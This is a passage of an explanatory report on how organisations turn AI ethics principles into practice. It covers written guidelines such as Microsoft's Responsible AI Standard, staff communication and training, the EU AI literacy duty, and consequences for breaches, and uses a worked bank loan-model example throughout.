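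| Baldwin and colleagues, 2024 | 60 managers of AI work | Actions the company takes to promote AI ethics | 60% | 60% | 52% | Not asked |
| Fifth Quadrant, 2025 | 418 AI decision makers in Australia | Standards "in place" and practices the organisation has carried out | 43% have their own, 94% have any | 24% | 31% | Not asked |

Combining these percentages into one average would be a mistake, because the result would depend more on the choice of question than on anything the surveys could reveal about organisations in general. For example, pooling the 60 managers in the Baldwin survey with the 418 Australian decision makers gives an estimate that 45% of organisations have guidelines, if the Australian figure covers only organisations with their own guidelines. The estimate rises to 90% if it covers those with any standard or guideline.

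The training figures have a similar problem. One answer managers could choose in the Baldwin survey was training employees in AI ethics, which could mean a single voluntary talk. The Australian question was about required training for developers and deployers. Even within the Australian survey, 24% of all organisations said they require this training, while 41% of the 259 that use generative AI said they provide regularly updated training on it. Because the second group is smaller, the two percentages represent almost the same number of organisations, about 100 and 106.

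The respondents differ as well. An executive answers for a whole organisation, while a manager recruited through Prolific may know only one team. Several managers could also work for the same company, and the survey would then count its guidelines more than once.

None of the six surveys gives a percentage for penalties. Their questions did not cover penalties, so the missing figure does not show that organisations rarely use them.

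## Written guidelines

Managers in the Baldwin survey named written guidelines at least as often as any other way of promoting AI ethics principles. A guideline tells staff what a principle requires of their work, and can be anything from a page of advice to a set of rules that a team must follow before it releases a product. Some related texts are easy to confuse with it:

- A principle names a value, such as transparency, but does not tell staff what to do about it.
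- A binding internal standard is a guideline that the employer requires staff to follow.
- A checklist is a list of items for a team to confirm. It can help the team apply a guideline, but it often leaves out how to judge whether an item is complete.
- A law applies whether or not the company agrees with it, and a court or regulator can enforce it.

Whether guidelines are binding or advisory matters most when a team doesn't follow them. The team has broken a rule only if the guidelines are binding, and it may have a good reason for ignoring advice.

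### Turning transparency into a requirement

Microsoft's (2022) internal standard for its product teams divides transparency into three separate goals. People who use a system's output to make decisions, or who are subject to those decisions, should be able to understand how the system behaves. Customers should know what the system can and cannot do. People should also know when they are dealing with AI. A chatbot that tells users it is AI but cannot explain its answers would meet only the third goal.

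Suppose the bank with the loan-scoring model adopts the principle "Our AI systems are transparent". A tester cannot mark that sentence as met or not met. The bank can rewrite it in five steps:

1. Decide who needs to understand what. "People whom we refuse a loan can understand why."
2. Choose something that staff can do about it. "Every refusal letter gives the reasons."
3. Define the terms. "The letter names the three factors that lowered the applicant's score most, in everyday language."
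4. Set a test and a pass mark. "A tester compares 200 randomly chosen letters with the model's calculations, and the factors must match in at least 198. Twenty people from outside the bank then read one letter each, and at least 16 must correctly explain the refusal."
5. Name the person responsible, the deadline and what follows a failure. "The head of lending confirms both results before each release. If either test fails, the release waits until the team has corrected the letters and repeated the tests."

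A tester who finds only 197 matching letters in a sample of 200 marks the requirement as not met, even if the head of lending thinks the letters are good enough. The bank can pass even when its letters as a whole fall short of the requirement, because the tester sees only a sample. If 3% of all the bank's letters named the wrong factors, about 6% of samples of 200 would contain two errors or fewer and pass.

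The principle did not determine any of the choices the bank made. The bank could have started with customers who received a loan at a higher interest rate, or required five factors instead of three. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argues that agreeing on a principle does not mean agreeing on the requirements derived from it, so each step needs its own justification. A letter could also meet the bank's requirement without helping the applicant, for example by correctly naming "length of credit history" but not explaining what the applicant could do about it.

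### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019 and published the second in 2022. It has since rebuilt the Standard, but the 2022 text is a detailed example of how a large company turns principles into binding rules.

According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, the Standard has three levels. Goals define what it means to uphold a principle, requirements set out how teams must do so, and practices help them do it. The 2022 version has 17 goals. Fourteen have their own requirements, and the other three refer teams to existing company rules on privacy, security and accessibility.

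Most of the requirements fall on the team that builds the system:

| Stage | What the team must do under the 2022 Standard |
|---|---|
| Before development starts | Complete an Impact Assessment, which records how the system could affect people, organisations and society, and obtain approval from the assigned reviewers |
| During design | If the system informs decisions about people, design it so that those who make the decisions and those subject to them can interpret its output |
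| Before release | Set release criteria, test the system against them and document the results |
| After release | Monitor the system, repeat certain tests and review the Impact Assessment at least once a year |

A team must also report any "Sensitive Use" to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide AI policy. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, this category covers systems that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, injure people physically or psychologically, or restrict human rights. A loan-scoring model would probably qualify.

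The Standard lets teams set their own pass marks. If a Microsoft team built the bank's model, it would have to choose a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive loans. A team worried about its deadline might choose a lenient limit. The reviewers could object, but the Standard contains no figure to compare it with.

Missing a release criterion does not automatically stop a release. What the team has to do depends on the problem:

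- If people cannot interpret the system's output well enough, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap until it can close it.
- If the difference between groups is above the team's maximum, the team reconsiders the design, documents any factors that justify the remaining difference and informs customers.
- If the system cannot meet its reliability criteria, the team reassesses the intended uses and updates the documentation.
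- If the evidence does not support an intended use, the team can stop promoting that use and tell current customers, fix the problem or discontinue the system.

For Sensitive Uses, the Office of Responsible AI helps write the plan and in some cases decides how to proceed. All these consequences apply to the system, and the 2022 text sets out no penalty for an employee who ignores a requirement. However, Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples before publishing it, and may cover discipline in other policies.

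The rebuilt Standard has one chapter for AI Microsoft develops and another for AI applications it gets from other companies. Core requirements apply to all models, platforms or applications, while others apply only in particular situations, such as when an AI agent acts on a user's behalf or a chatbot holds emotionally sensitive conversations. Staff answer a few factual questions about their product, and an internal process directs them to the requirements that apply.

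Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release, and more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses. These counts don't measure how often reviews change a product, but one of the company's case studies describes a change. The team testing MAI-Image-1, an image generator, found that the model might depict children when a prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless images. Microsoft chose this example, so it may not be typical.

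### Why practitioners find guidelines too abstract

Many practitioners work with much less specific guidance. Deng and colleagues found complaints in more than 100 papers that guidance is too abstract, and these complaints have continued into 2024 and 2025.

One cause is that the same text often has to serve very different teams. Mittelstadt argues that the variety of people and interests involved in AI pushes any search for common values towards abstract language. A sentence that suits both a loan model and a chatbot is probably too general to guide either team's daily work.

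General guidance may also fail to match the stages of a project. For a 2024 study in the review, Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Their organisations struggled to apply guidelines published by major technology companies, largely because the guidelines were not tied to particular stages of development. If the bank told its team only to "check for bias", an analyst would not know whether to check the historical loan data, the finished model or the decisions of the loan officers who use it. Many tools help only with the finished model, although bias can enter earlier, when people label the data or decide what the model should predict.

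Industries have different needs too. Hospital developers want tools that take account of clinical guidelines. Lenders have to work with their industry's definitions of discrimination and with limits on collecting demographic data, which can make it hard to compare groups. Similarly, a fairness test for a model that approves or rejects applicants is little help to a team whose chatbot manipulates people emotionally.

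The people who write guidelines may be unable to fill these gaps. Several studies in the review found that staff with backgrounds in law, ethics or design struggled to turn policies into instructions that engineers could use.

Most papers that call for more specific guidance do not explain how to produce it. Nineteen of the 161 papers proposed a tool or guideline for a particular kind of system, industry or stage of work, and many of these involved practitioners in the design. Bogucka and colleagues, for example, developed an impact assessment template with AI developers and compliance specialists. It was praised for matching the EU's AI Act and fitting into existing ways of working. In a study by Madaio and colleagues, data scientists and product managers added their adapted fairness checklists to tools they already used. Earlier studies had rarely found such checklists in daily use.

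Tailoring therefore seems to make guidance easier to use. There is much less evidence that it makes AI systems fairer or safer, because most of the research records practitioners' opinions and accounts of their work.

Specific tools can also give false reassurance. In a 2023 study, Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. A guideline that required only "a fairness measure" would allow this. The bank could prevent it by naming the measure before the team sees any results.

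### Mittelstadt's argument about principles

Many sets of AI principles closely resembled the principles of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt doubted in 2019 that principles could do for AI what they had done for medicine. Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacked four things that medicine has: common aims and duties to patients, a long professional tradition, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong accountability.

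Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's best interests. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and private companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals and drug companies also face financial pressure, but argues that strict regulation protects patients from it. This contrast with medicine still largely holds in 2026. New laws have given AI companies specific obligations, such as California's requirement to disclose information about training data, but disclosure does not oblige a lender to put an applicant's interests before its own. Practitioners also still report that AI ethics work has low priority, as one would expect if the contrast holds.

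Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and its worst failures led to new rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses in the United States. AI developers come from many fields and may never learn whom their systems have harmed. Deng and colleagues describe specialist jobs and routine fairness testing that barely existed in 2019, so this has partly changed. But these norms mostly belong to individual employers, and an engineer who moves from Microsoft to a start-up may find that none of them apply.

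The lack of methods is the problem that has changed most. In 2019, most research on building values into technology had taken place in universities, where there was less commercial pressure. Practitioners now use fairness toolkits, checklists and impact assessments in ordinary product work. But Mittelstadt criticised the lack of proven methods, and with so few controlled experiments, researchers still know far more about whether companies use these methods than about whether they work.

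A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose their licence, whereas someone expelled from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) can go on writing software. Mittelstadt thought stronger legal and professional accountability was unlikely in the near term. That now looks too pessimistic about the law. According to Microsoft, by 2026 the EU's AI Act was moving into enforcement and new AI laws were taking effect in US states and elsewhere. But these laws mainly apply to companies and do not create a licence that an individual developer could lose.

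Even where the premises hold, they support only the modest conclusion in the paper's title. Mittelstadt acknowledges that principles do not guarantee ethical conduct in medicine either. A company can also provide some of what a profession would, such as detailed standards, training and the dismissal of people who ignore the rules. Putting outsiders' interests first when they conflict with its own will be much harder, so the lack of a duty to the people affected seems the most serious of the four problems. Better guidelines alone will not solve it. Mittelstadt's own recommendations include independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk AI.

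### The experiment with the ACM code

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the experiment that led Hagendorff to conclude that codes of ethics have almost no effect. The participants were 63 students and 105 professionals. The students came from a third-year software engineering course and received extra credit. A research firm recruited the professionals, who were US developers with at least five years' experience.

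Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that it was based on strong ethical standards. For each of the eleven situations, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

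The researchers based most of the situations on questions that developers posted in an online forum, but one resembled a legal dispute between the self-driving car company Waymo and Uber. In it, a developer could either copy data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home or stay later at the office. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay at the office, whether or not they had seen the code.

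The researchers also checked which students had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the company's page. Even after excluding the two students who had done neither, the code made no significant difference in any situation. The researchers did not track the professionals this way, so some may hardly have read the code.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The two groups of professionals had 49 and 56 members. If half of those without the code chose a particular action, the code would have had to change that share by about 27 percentage points for an 80% chance of a significant result. Among the students, the change would have had to be about 35 points. Both figures would be larger after the researchers' correction for running several tests. In the hard-drive situation, so many people already chose to stay at the office that the code could not have raised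 the share by that much.

Written scenarios may also be too weak a test, because choosing the honest answer on a questionnaire does not risk angering a manager or missing a deadline. A code may be most useful when a developer faces those pressures and can cite it to refuse an instruction. But good intentions are easier to state than to act on, so if a code does not improve even what people say they would do, there is less reason to expect it to improve what they do.

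Research on codes in other fields gives more mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies that found fewer unethical decisions with a code and two that found no significant effect. They report that these studies also used simulated decisions, so the use of scenarios cannot fully explain why the ACM code had no measurable effect. Part of the reason may be that the comparison group had also been told that their company valued ethics. The kind of code may matter too. Mittelstadt describes the ACM code as short and theoretical, and cites a review that found an effect only when organisations made a code part of their culture and enforced it. The experiment did not test a specific requirement like the bank's rule on refusal letters.

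Another situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars appear cleaner during official tests. The published answers imply that 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write such software, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases might influence developers where a code of ethics does not. But the researchers did not choose which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics.

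## Communication and training

A guideline only affects staff who know about it and can use it. Organisations therefore use communication to tell staff what the principles are, and training to teach staff how to apply them. In the Baldwin survey, seven managers wrote about communicating guidelines and seven about educating employees.

### Telling staff and teaching them

Suppose a bank emails its analysts to say it has adopted a fairness principle. The email could change what an analyst does if they already know how to test a model for bias but didn't realise the bank expected it. The analyst can also cite the email when a manager wants to skip the test. But it won't help them decide whether to compare loan approval rates among all applicants or only among people who repaid.

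A course could teach that by having the analysts work with the loan model's figures, find the 14-point gap themselves and explain why it disappears when they look only at people who repaid. But even a well-trained analyst cannot run the comparison if the bank does not record applicants' sex or the manager allows no time for it.

Whether an organisation needs communication or training more depends on whether its staff don't know about a principle or can't apply it. If 95% of a bank's analysts know about a principle and 40% of those can apply it, 38% of all analysts can apply it (0.95 × 0.4). Telling the remaining 5% about it would raise that to 40% at most. Training the analysts who already know about it, so that 80% of them can apply it, would raise it to 76%.

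### Kelley's interviews

*Employee Perceptions of the Effective Adoption of AI Principles* (Kelley, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how companies communicate AI principles. The study, which identified eleven components of adoption, drew on 49 interviews with employees of 24 financial organisations in 11 countries, held between December 2019 and July 2020. The interviews lasted 40 minutes on average. All the participants worked with AI, and they ranged from junior data scientists to a chief analytics officer.

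Kelley searched online for financial organisations with AI principles, contacted the people who led AI ethics there and asked them to suggest others. These leaders may have recommended colleagues who supported their programmes. About 35% of those contacted agreed to take part, and 32 of the 49 participants came from Canada and Singapore. The organisations were large and closely regulated, so a start-up might have quite different problems.

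The study measured what employees thought would help, and did not test whether any practice changed behaviour. Kelley called a component "important" if more than half of the participants discussed it and "potentially important" if 15% to 50% did. Participants discussed most of the components because the interviewer asked about them, so a practice could count as important because it was easy to talk about.

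The interviews also took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release. These organisations aimed their AI principles at the fairly small group of employees who worked with AI. Today a bank's call-centre staff may use a chatbot to draft replies to customers, so the bank also has to decide what those staff need to know.

### Who needs to hear about the principles

About two-thirds of participants thought as many AI staff as possible should receive the principles, even if some did not fully understand them. The others questioned whether this was necessary and preferred to focus on managers and executives. One manager in Singapore wanted to let data scientists look for any interesting patterns and have others decide afterwards what was safe to release.

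That approach can miss harm that happens before release or that the manager cannot recognise at release. Many of an analyst's decisions are hard to see in a finished model. If an analyst at the bank deletes the column recording applicants' sex because the model does not use it, a reviewer can no longer compare the model's results for men and women. An analyst may also look at personal data that customers never agreed to share for that purpose, even if no product results. People who choose the data or decide what a model should predict therefore need the principles from the start. The case for sending the principles to everyone else who works with AI is weaker.

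Reach also says little about attention. A manager in the UK thought colleagues had read the principles "because they wanted to look good".

### Channels, sign-off and repetition

Participants first heard about the principles by helping to write them, from a manager, from an AI ethics officer or team, or through internal marketing. They expressed no preference between formal and informal channels, but suggested that leaving practitioners out of the drafting could make adoption harder.

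The drug company AstraZeneca agreed its AI ethics principles after extensive consultation with employees and outside experts, according to *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, a case study of the company. The study argues that managers and developers will not prioritise a policy they don't understand or agree with, but will probably adopt one that helps them in their daily work, even without orders from above. Consultation may also make developers more familiar with the principles, since they have to read them to discuss the wording.

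Some employers require staff to sign a statement that they have received their business code. When Kelley asked about doing this for AI principles, 30 of the 49 participants said it was too early or not a priority. A signature would show that an employee had received the text, which could matter in a later disciplinary case, but not that they had read it.

Participants from just over half of the organisations stressed the need to repeat the message. They mentioned emails, intranet pages, lunchtime talks and executives' speeches. One employer in South Africa went well beyond such messages by asking job candidates to build a model and say whether it discriminated by age or gender.

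Repeated messages also take up employees' attention. The AstraZeneca study notes that this attention is limited and that employees already receive a great deal of information. A tenth email about fairness may be less effective than one reminder that appears when an analyst submits a model for review.

### Clear wording and outside publicity

Clear communication was important to 27 of the 49 participants (55%). They wanted definitions of words such as "AI", "fairness" and "explainability". Some organisations used slogans or memory aids. A bank executive in Singapore met representatives from every country where the bank operated to find wording that staff in both Indonesia and London would understand.

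About a quarter of the organisations had not shared their principles outside the company. Another quarter had published them through an annual report, a website or the media. A further quarter had prepared a summary for outsiders and kept the full text internal. The rest had adopted principles that were already public, such as those of Singapore's financial regulator.

A few participants whose organisations published their principles dismissed doing so as ethics washing, an attempt to look ethical without changing anything. A manager in Canada whose bank had introduced and advertised training said "it's a signal and it's not effective". A UK manager complained that people used the principles as an excuse not to do things.

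These are the views of a few people, and the Canadian manager may not have known what the training achieved in other teams. Still, employees who build the models are well placed to notice when their own work hasn't changed. Their criticism also fits Ahmed and Jia's suggestion that companies publish principles partly to attract AI scientists.

### Training at the financial organisations

Two-thirds of the 24 organisations had a training programme on their AI principles, and most participants expected it to help. Nearly three-quarters of participants spoke of colleagues who were unfamiliar with algorithms, and a UK manager said this unfamiliarity led people to resist the ethics work. Half thought data scientists would benefit from training because their education often leaves out ethics. A manager in Thailand guessed that half or fewer of new data scientists had learned anything about AI ethics.

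Executives strongly favoured mandatory training, while managers were more hesitant. Kelley compares this with earlier research in which senior managers viewed ethics in their organisations more positively than lower-level employees did. Managers may also hesitate because they have to fit the training into their teams' schedules. A few participants expected staff to resist a compulsory course because it would feel like any other corporate training. One participant admitted attending a session without doing all the required reading.

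Most programmes combined online and in-person teaching, usually with in-person sessions for senior leaders and online courses for junior staff. This gives the people who build the models less opportunity to ask questions or discuss a difficult case. A bank with thousands of analysts may be unable to avoid this, but it could at least reserve some live sessions for teams working on its riskiest systems.

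All but one of the organisations with a programme used internal trainers. An AI ethics expert usually led the in-person sessions, and was sometimes the person Kelley interviewed. Some of the favourable opinions may therefore have come from people judging their own courses. An executive in Australia, for example, said the effect of teaching people about machine learning was "like night and day", but had taught only a few.

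### What controlled studies and reviews have measured

A course can change knowledge, judgement or conduct, and it may improve the first two without affecting the third. At the bank, an analyst shows knowledge by stating the five-point limit in the fairness guideline, and judgement by recognising in a written case that a model needs a closer look. Conduct is what the analyst does with a real model two days before its release.

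Researchers have tested general ethics training much more than training in AI ethics. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* combined the results of 25 programmes and found that they had little overall effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour and awareness. It also found that effectiveness varied with the content, the teaching methods and the criteria used to judge success.

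In *What is working, what is not, and what we need to know*, Medeiros, Watts and colleagues examined both workplace ethics training and business school ethics courses. They point out that requirements to teach ethics rarely specify how, what or where, so approaches differ starkly. The average effect of such varied courses therefore does little to help an employer choose between a recorded lecture and a workshop on real cases. Across reviews of ethics teaching, the estimated benefit ranges from minimal to moderate, and interactive programmes tend to do better.

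*The effect and comparison of training in ethical decision-making* reports a randomised trial that compared two of these methods. Researchers randomly assigned 66 nurses with below-average scores for moral reasoning to lectures, group discussions or no training, with 22 in each group. Before and after the training, the nurses completed a test based on nursing dilemmas, along with questionnaires on moral distress and moral sensitivity. Nurses in the discussion group were more likely than those in the lecture group to improve their score for principled thinking.

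The trial reports an odds ratio of 13.1 for this difference. The odds of improving are the number of nurses who improved divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is the discussion group's odds divided by the lecture group's. If 30% of the lecture group had improved, this ratio would mean that about 85% of the discussion group did.

The effect is probably much less certain than that suggests. The published 95% interval runs from 3.2 to 16.0, and an estimate from this type of analysis should normally lie near the square root of their product, about 7.2, so at least one of the published figures is probably wrong. At the lower limit of 3.2, the 85% in the example would fall to 58%. The trial supports discussion over lectures, but an employer should not rely on the reported size of the effect. The trial also measured nurses' answers to tests and questionnaires, and did not observe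 how they treated patients.

Studies of conduct are harder to find, even for training that many employers offer. *The impact of diversity training on workplace behavior*, a meta-analysis, found 12 studies of whether trainees apply diversity training at work. There is far less evidence for AI ethics training. The review by Deng and colleagues includes only two controlled experiments on any subject.

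A course can also harm some employees without this showing in the average result. In an interview published by LRN, a company that sells compliance training, a researcher describes a test of prompts that employers often use, such as asking employees whether they would be proud for their family to hear about a project. The prompts helped employees with a strong sense of ethics, but employees with a weaker one became more likely to decide unethically because they used the question to justify what they wanted to do. LRN has a commercial interest in tailored training, so this result needs independent confirmation.

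An employer that tracked only the average could miss such an effect. Suppose 70 of 100 employees have a strong sense of ethics, and training raises the share of them who decide well from 80% to 90%. Among the other 30, the share falls from 50% to 40%. The total who decide well still rises from 71 to 75, so the employer would conclude that the training had worked.

### Why a completion rate shows only attendance

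Employers usually know how many people have finished a course. Of the few organisations in Kelley's study that measured adherence to their principles, at least two counted the people they had trained. Completion records are easy to collect and help employers find people who have missed the course, but an employee can finish an online module without paying attention to it.

If 190 of a bank's 200 analysts finish its fairness course, the completion rate is 95%. The bank could then ask all 200 to review a small set of loan decisions with an unexplained gap between men and women. If 70 find the gap and identify what the guideline requires, 35% can apply this part of the course. Some of those 70 may have been able to do so already, so the bank would also need results from a similar exercise before the course to estimate how much the course helped.

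Counting attendance can hide ineffective training. The survey company Gallup found that employees who gave their training one of the three lowest ratings were less likely to know where to report unethical behaviour than employees who had not taken part in any programme. Among those who rated their employer's compliance programme as excellent, 84% strongly agreed that they knew where to report it.

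Poor training may have confused people, or employees who distrust their employer may both rate its training badly and pay less attention to its reporting channels. Companies with serious problems may also be more likely to require training. Whatever the cause, an employer that looked only at attendance could not distinguish employees who found the course useless from those who learned from it.

The bank could measure how training affects conduct by training some teams later than others. It might train 20 of its 40 model-building teams, chosen at random, in January and the rest in July. From February to June, reviewers who don't know which teams have been trained would check whether each new model had a proper fairness comparison. If the trained teams did better than the untrained teams in February but no better in June, the effect would probably have faded. This would cost more than a completion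 report, but the bank already has to review the models.

### What practitioners say training lacks

Recent research suggests that many practitioners find it easier to recognise an ethical problem than to decide what to do about it. A 2026 survey by Evans and Maris found that practitioners' confidence varied across professional tasks, and that they had particular difficulty turning ethics requirements into design measures. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) report that participants wanted training to include practice in applying the principles, realistic and sufficiently complex cases, and concrete tools.

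Engineers in other studies have described similar gaps. Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51. They concluded that organisations do not put ethical guidelines into practice well enough, and that practitioners need both ethical and technical competence. The researchers recruited participants mainly through their own contacts and online forums. About half of the survey respondents worked in software development and 27.5% in both software and AI, so many may have had little experience building AI systems.

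People who use AI at work need a different kind of training. For example, a course on bias testing would be of little use to a loan officer who needs to know when to doubt a chatbot's summary of an application. Cambridge Network reports that many of the senior leaders interviewed by the Institute of Business Ethics and Acteon said there was too little emphasis on teaching people to think critically about AI outputs. Some said that adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly.

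Prégent and Grinbaum, who work at a French research centre, designed a three-hour course to meet the needs that Evans and Maris identified. After half an hour of theory, participants spend 90 minutes in groups of up to seven on a case based on a real use of AI:

1. They identify the ethical problems and select the most serious.
2. They link each problem to one of seven requirements from an EU assessment list, such as transparency or human oversight.
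3. They choose technical or organisational measures from a prepared collection, or write their own, and defend their choice.
4. If time remains, they look for conflicts between the requirements and adjust the measures.

The groups then present and compare their answers, and there is rarely a single correct one. Staff might object to software that profiles their behaviour at work because it invades their privacy, because it is unfair or because nobody has explained it, and each objection could lead to a different measure. In a simpler exercise, a chatbot user who is panicking asks for privacy. Participants discuss whether the chatbot should alert someone else and, if so, whether it should tell the user.

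In early pilots, participants had trouble linking problems to requirements, a step the designers had thought might seem intuitive. That finding is useful for improving the course, but only a comparison with untrained staff could show whether the course changes what people build. The version for beginners spends an hour on theory and leaves out choosing measures, the skill that participants in the Evans and Maris survey found particularly difficult. An employer that can offer its engineers only one session should probably choose the full version.

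### The EU's AI literacy duty

EU law requires organisations to address their staff's understanding of AI, but the EU made this duty less demanding in 2026. Article 4 of the AI Act had required all providers (broadly, organisations that develop AI systems and supply them or put them into use) and deployers (those that use AI systems in their work) to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that article. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the official text.

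Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and other people who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. They have to take account of:

- these people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training;
- the context in which they will use the AI systems;
- the people on whom they will use the systems.

Under the new article, organisations do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". It also requires the European Commission and member states to support organisations' efforts, and requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

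The regulation gives two main reasons for the change: strict obligations did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and they created an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. A five-person company that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions has less need of a formal programme than a bank that builds its own loan model. But the bank no longer has to ensure any particular result, so it has lost a legal reason to find out whether its training works.

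AI literacy is also different from knowing an employer's AI ethics principles. The regulation links AI literacy to the skills needed to make informed decisions about deploying AI, and the article does not mention company principles. The bank could probably meet much of the duty without mentioning its fairness principle, by teaching loan officers how the scoring model works, when it makes mistakes and how those mistakes affect applicants. An attendance list would help show that the bank had taken some measures. But if analysts, loan officers and call-centre staff had all watched the same general video, the bank might struggle to show that it had accounted for differences in their knowledge and work.

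## Consequences for ignoring or breaking the principles

An analyst who knows the bank's fairness guideline and has taken its course may still skip the comparison when a release is running late. The bank then has to decide whether anything should happen to the analyst, the model or both. Surveys of AI practitioners rarely covered penalties, and only one manager quoted in the Baldwin survey mentioned "stringent measures". Kelley's interviews at financial organisations provide more detail on what employees expect. Evidence on whether penalties change behaviour comes mostly from research on information security policies, the rules staff must follow to protect an organisation's data and computer systems.

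### Five kinds of consequence

Consequences differ in who bears them and in what the organisation has to establish first:

- Discipline ranges from a reprimand to dismissal. It falls on a person, so the employer should be able to show what that person did and that they knew the rule or should have known it.
- Loss of pay or promotion also falls on a person, often through the annual appraisal. It may come many months after the conduct that led to it.
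- A blocked launch falls on a product. The reviewer has to show only that the product fails a requirement, whoever is to blame.
- Correction without blame means that the team repairs the system and the organisation changes whatever allowed the problem, but nobody faces a penalty.
- Reward for good conduct gives staff a reason to act well before anything goes wrong. A bank might pay a bonus to a tester whose report delays a release.

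Blocked launches and punishments can overlap. If a bank team's bonus depends on releasing a model by June, a launch blocked until August costs the team money even though the bank has accused nobody of wrongdoing. Staff may then see the blocked launch as a punishment and try just as hard to avoid it.

### Four cases at the bank

**A developer hides a test result that shows bias.** The developer runs the required comparison, finds the 14-point gap between men and women, and deletes the result before the reviewer can see it. This is the clearest case for discipline, because the developer knew about the problem and hid it from others. The bank should still check for an innocent explanation, such as a test that used the wrong data and that the developer meant to run again. If the logs show that the developer saw the result and then filed a form reporting no gap, an innocent explanation is hard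 to believe. The bank should also hold the release whether or not the developer was honest, because the model treats applicants the same way in either case.

**A developer follows the process and the model is still biased.** The comparison between men and women shows a gap of only three points, so the bank releases the model. Months later, the bank discovers that the model rejects far more applicants over 60 than loan officers used to. The guideline never required a comparison by age. Disciplining the developer would punish one person for an omission in the bank's rules and teach other developers that following the process does not protect them. The bank would do better to withdraw the model, reconsider the rejected applications and add age to the guideline, without blaming the developer.

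**A team skips an optional guideline to meet a deadline.** The bank recommends, but does not require, that people from outside the team read the refusal letters. The team skips this step to save two days. It has broken no rule, so discipline would be hard to justify, but a manager can still ask for the reason and write it down. If ten teams give the same reason, the bank has to allow more time, accept that its advice has no effect, or make the guideline binding so that skipping it in future is a breach. The executive who set the deadline may bear more responsibility than the team.

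**A client misuses the finished system.** The bank licenses its loan model to another company, which uses it to screen job applicants. None of the bank's developers did this, so the main consequences come through the contract. The bank can suspend the client's access or end the agreement if it runs the model on its own computers. If it has handed over a copy, it may not even find out about the misuse. The bank should also ask what its own staff knew. A salesperson who had heard about the plan and kept quiet to save the deal may deserve discipline.

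Only the hidden test result obviously warrants punishing a person. So a company that rarely disciplines anyone over its AI principles may be lax, or it may have few cases that warrant discipline. The number of penalties does not show which, unless the company also records how many breaches it found and what it did about each.

### What Kelley's interviewees expected

Employees of financial organisations similarly distinguished dishonesty from honest error. About two-thirds of Kelley's participants thought that existing penalties for breaking the business code, such as dismissal or prosecution, could apply to malicious breaches of the AI principles. A manager in the United States described a clear process for deciding the level of punishment under the employer's wider ethics policies.

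A bank executive in Singapore gave the most specific account of a penalty. Employees who break the bank's principles receive negative "conduct points", which can reduce their year-end bonus and harm their chances of promotion. The executive was describing a general scheme, so the account does not show that anyone had lost a bonus over AI. Most of what the participants said about penalties was also hypothetical, describing what could happen to a colleague who broke principles that were still new.

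About half of the participants expected a breach without malice to lead to an investigation into its cause but no direct penalty. A Canadian executive expected "repercussions", but not a financial penalty or one affecting a person's job. A handful of participants thought the organisation would write a report on what had gone wrong and share it internally. Kelley cites earlier research on business codes, which found that telling staff about breaches and the resulting discipline helps a company put its code into effect. That research recommends that employers do this only for serious violations and leave out names.

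Dividing breaches into malicious and non-malicious leaves no suitable category for people who knowingly break a rule for convenience. A team that deliberately skips a mandatory review to save two days means no harm, but it has not made an honest mistake. An employer with only two categories would have to treat that team either as malicious or like a developer who did everything right. It needs a third category for these cases, with penalties well short of dismissal for a first breach.

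No participant knew of a reward at their organisation for following the AI principles. Some in Canada, Singapore and Europe thought rewards for ethical conduct were unnecessary, because employees should behave ethically anyway. Participants elsewhere were more open to rewards. In South Africa, one executive's employer ran an annual competition in which staff who reported fraud or other misconduct could win money. This is weak evidence of national differences, because these are a few people's views and only two of the 49 participants worked in South Africa.

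In the study's summary, Kelley concludes that audits, penalties, communication about violations and incentives all help organisations adopt AI principles. The interviews cannot support that conclusion for incentives, because the participants had never seen an AI-specific incentive at work and could only guess at its effect.

### Audits and measurement

An organisation can penalise a breach only if someone notices it. About a quarter of the 24 organisations (roughly six) used audits to track adoption of their AI principles. Internal auditors were expected to look at policies, standards and controls. Organisations were using or considering outside auditors for technical checks on the algorithms, and one Canadian bank's audit group was still discussing with outside firms how those firms would do the checks.

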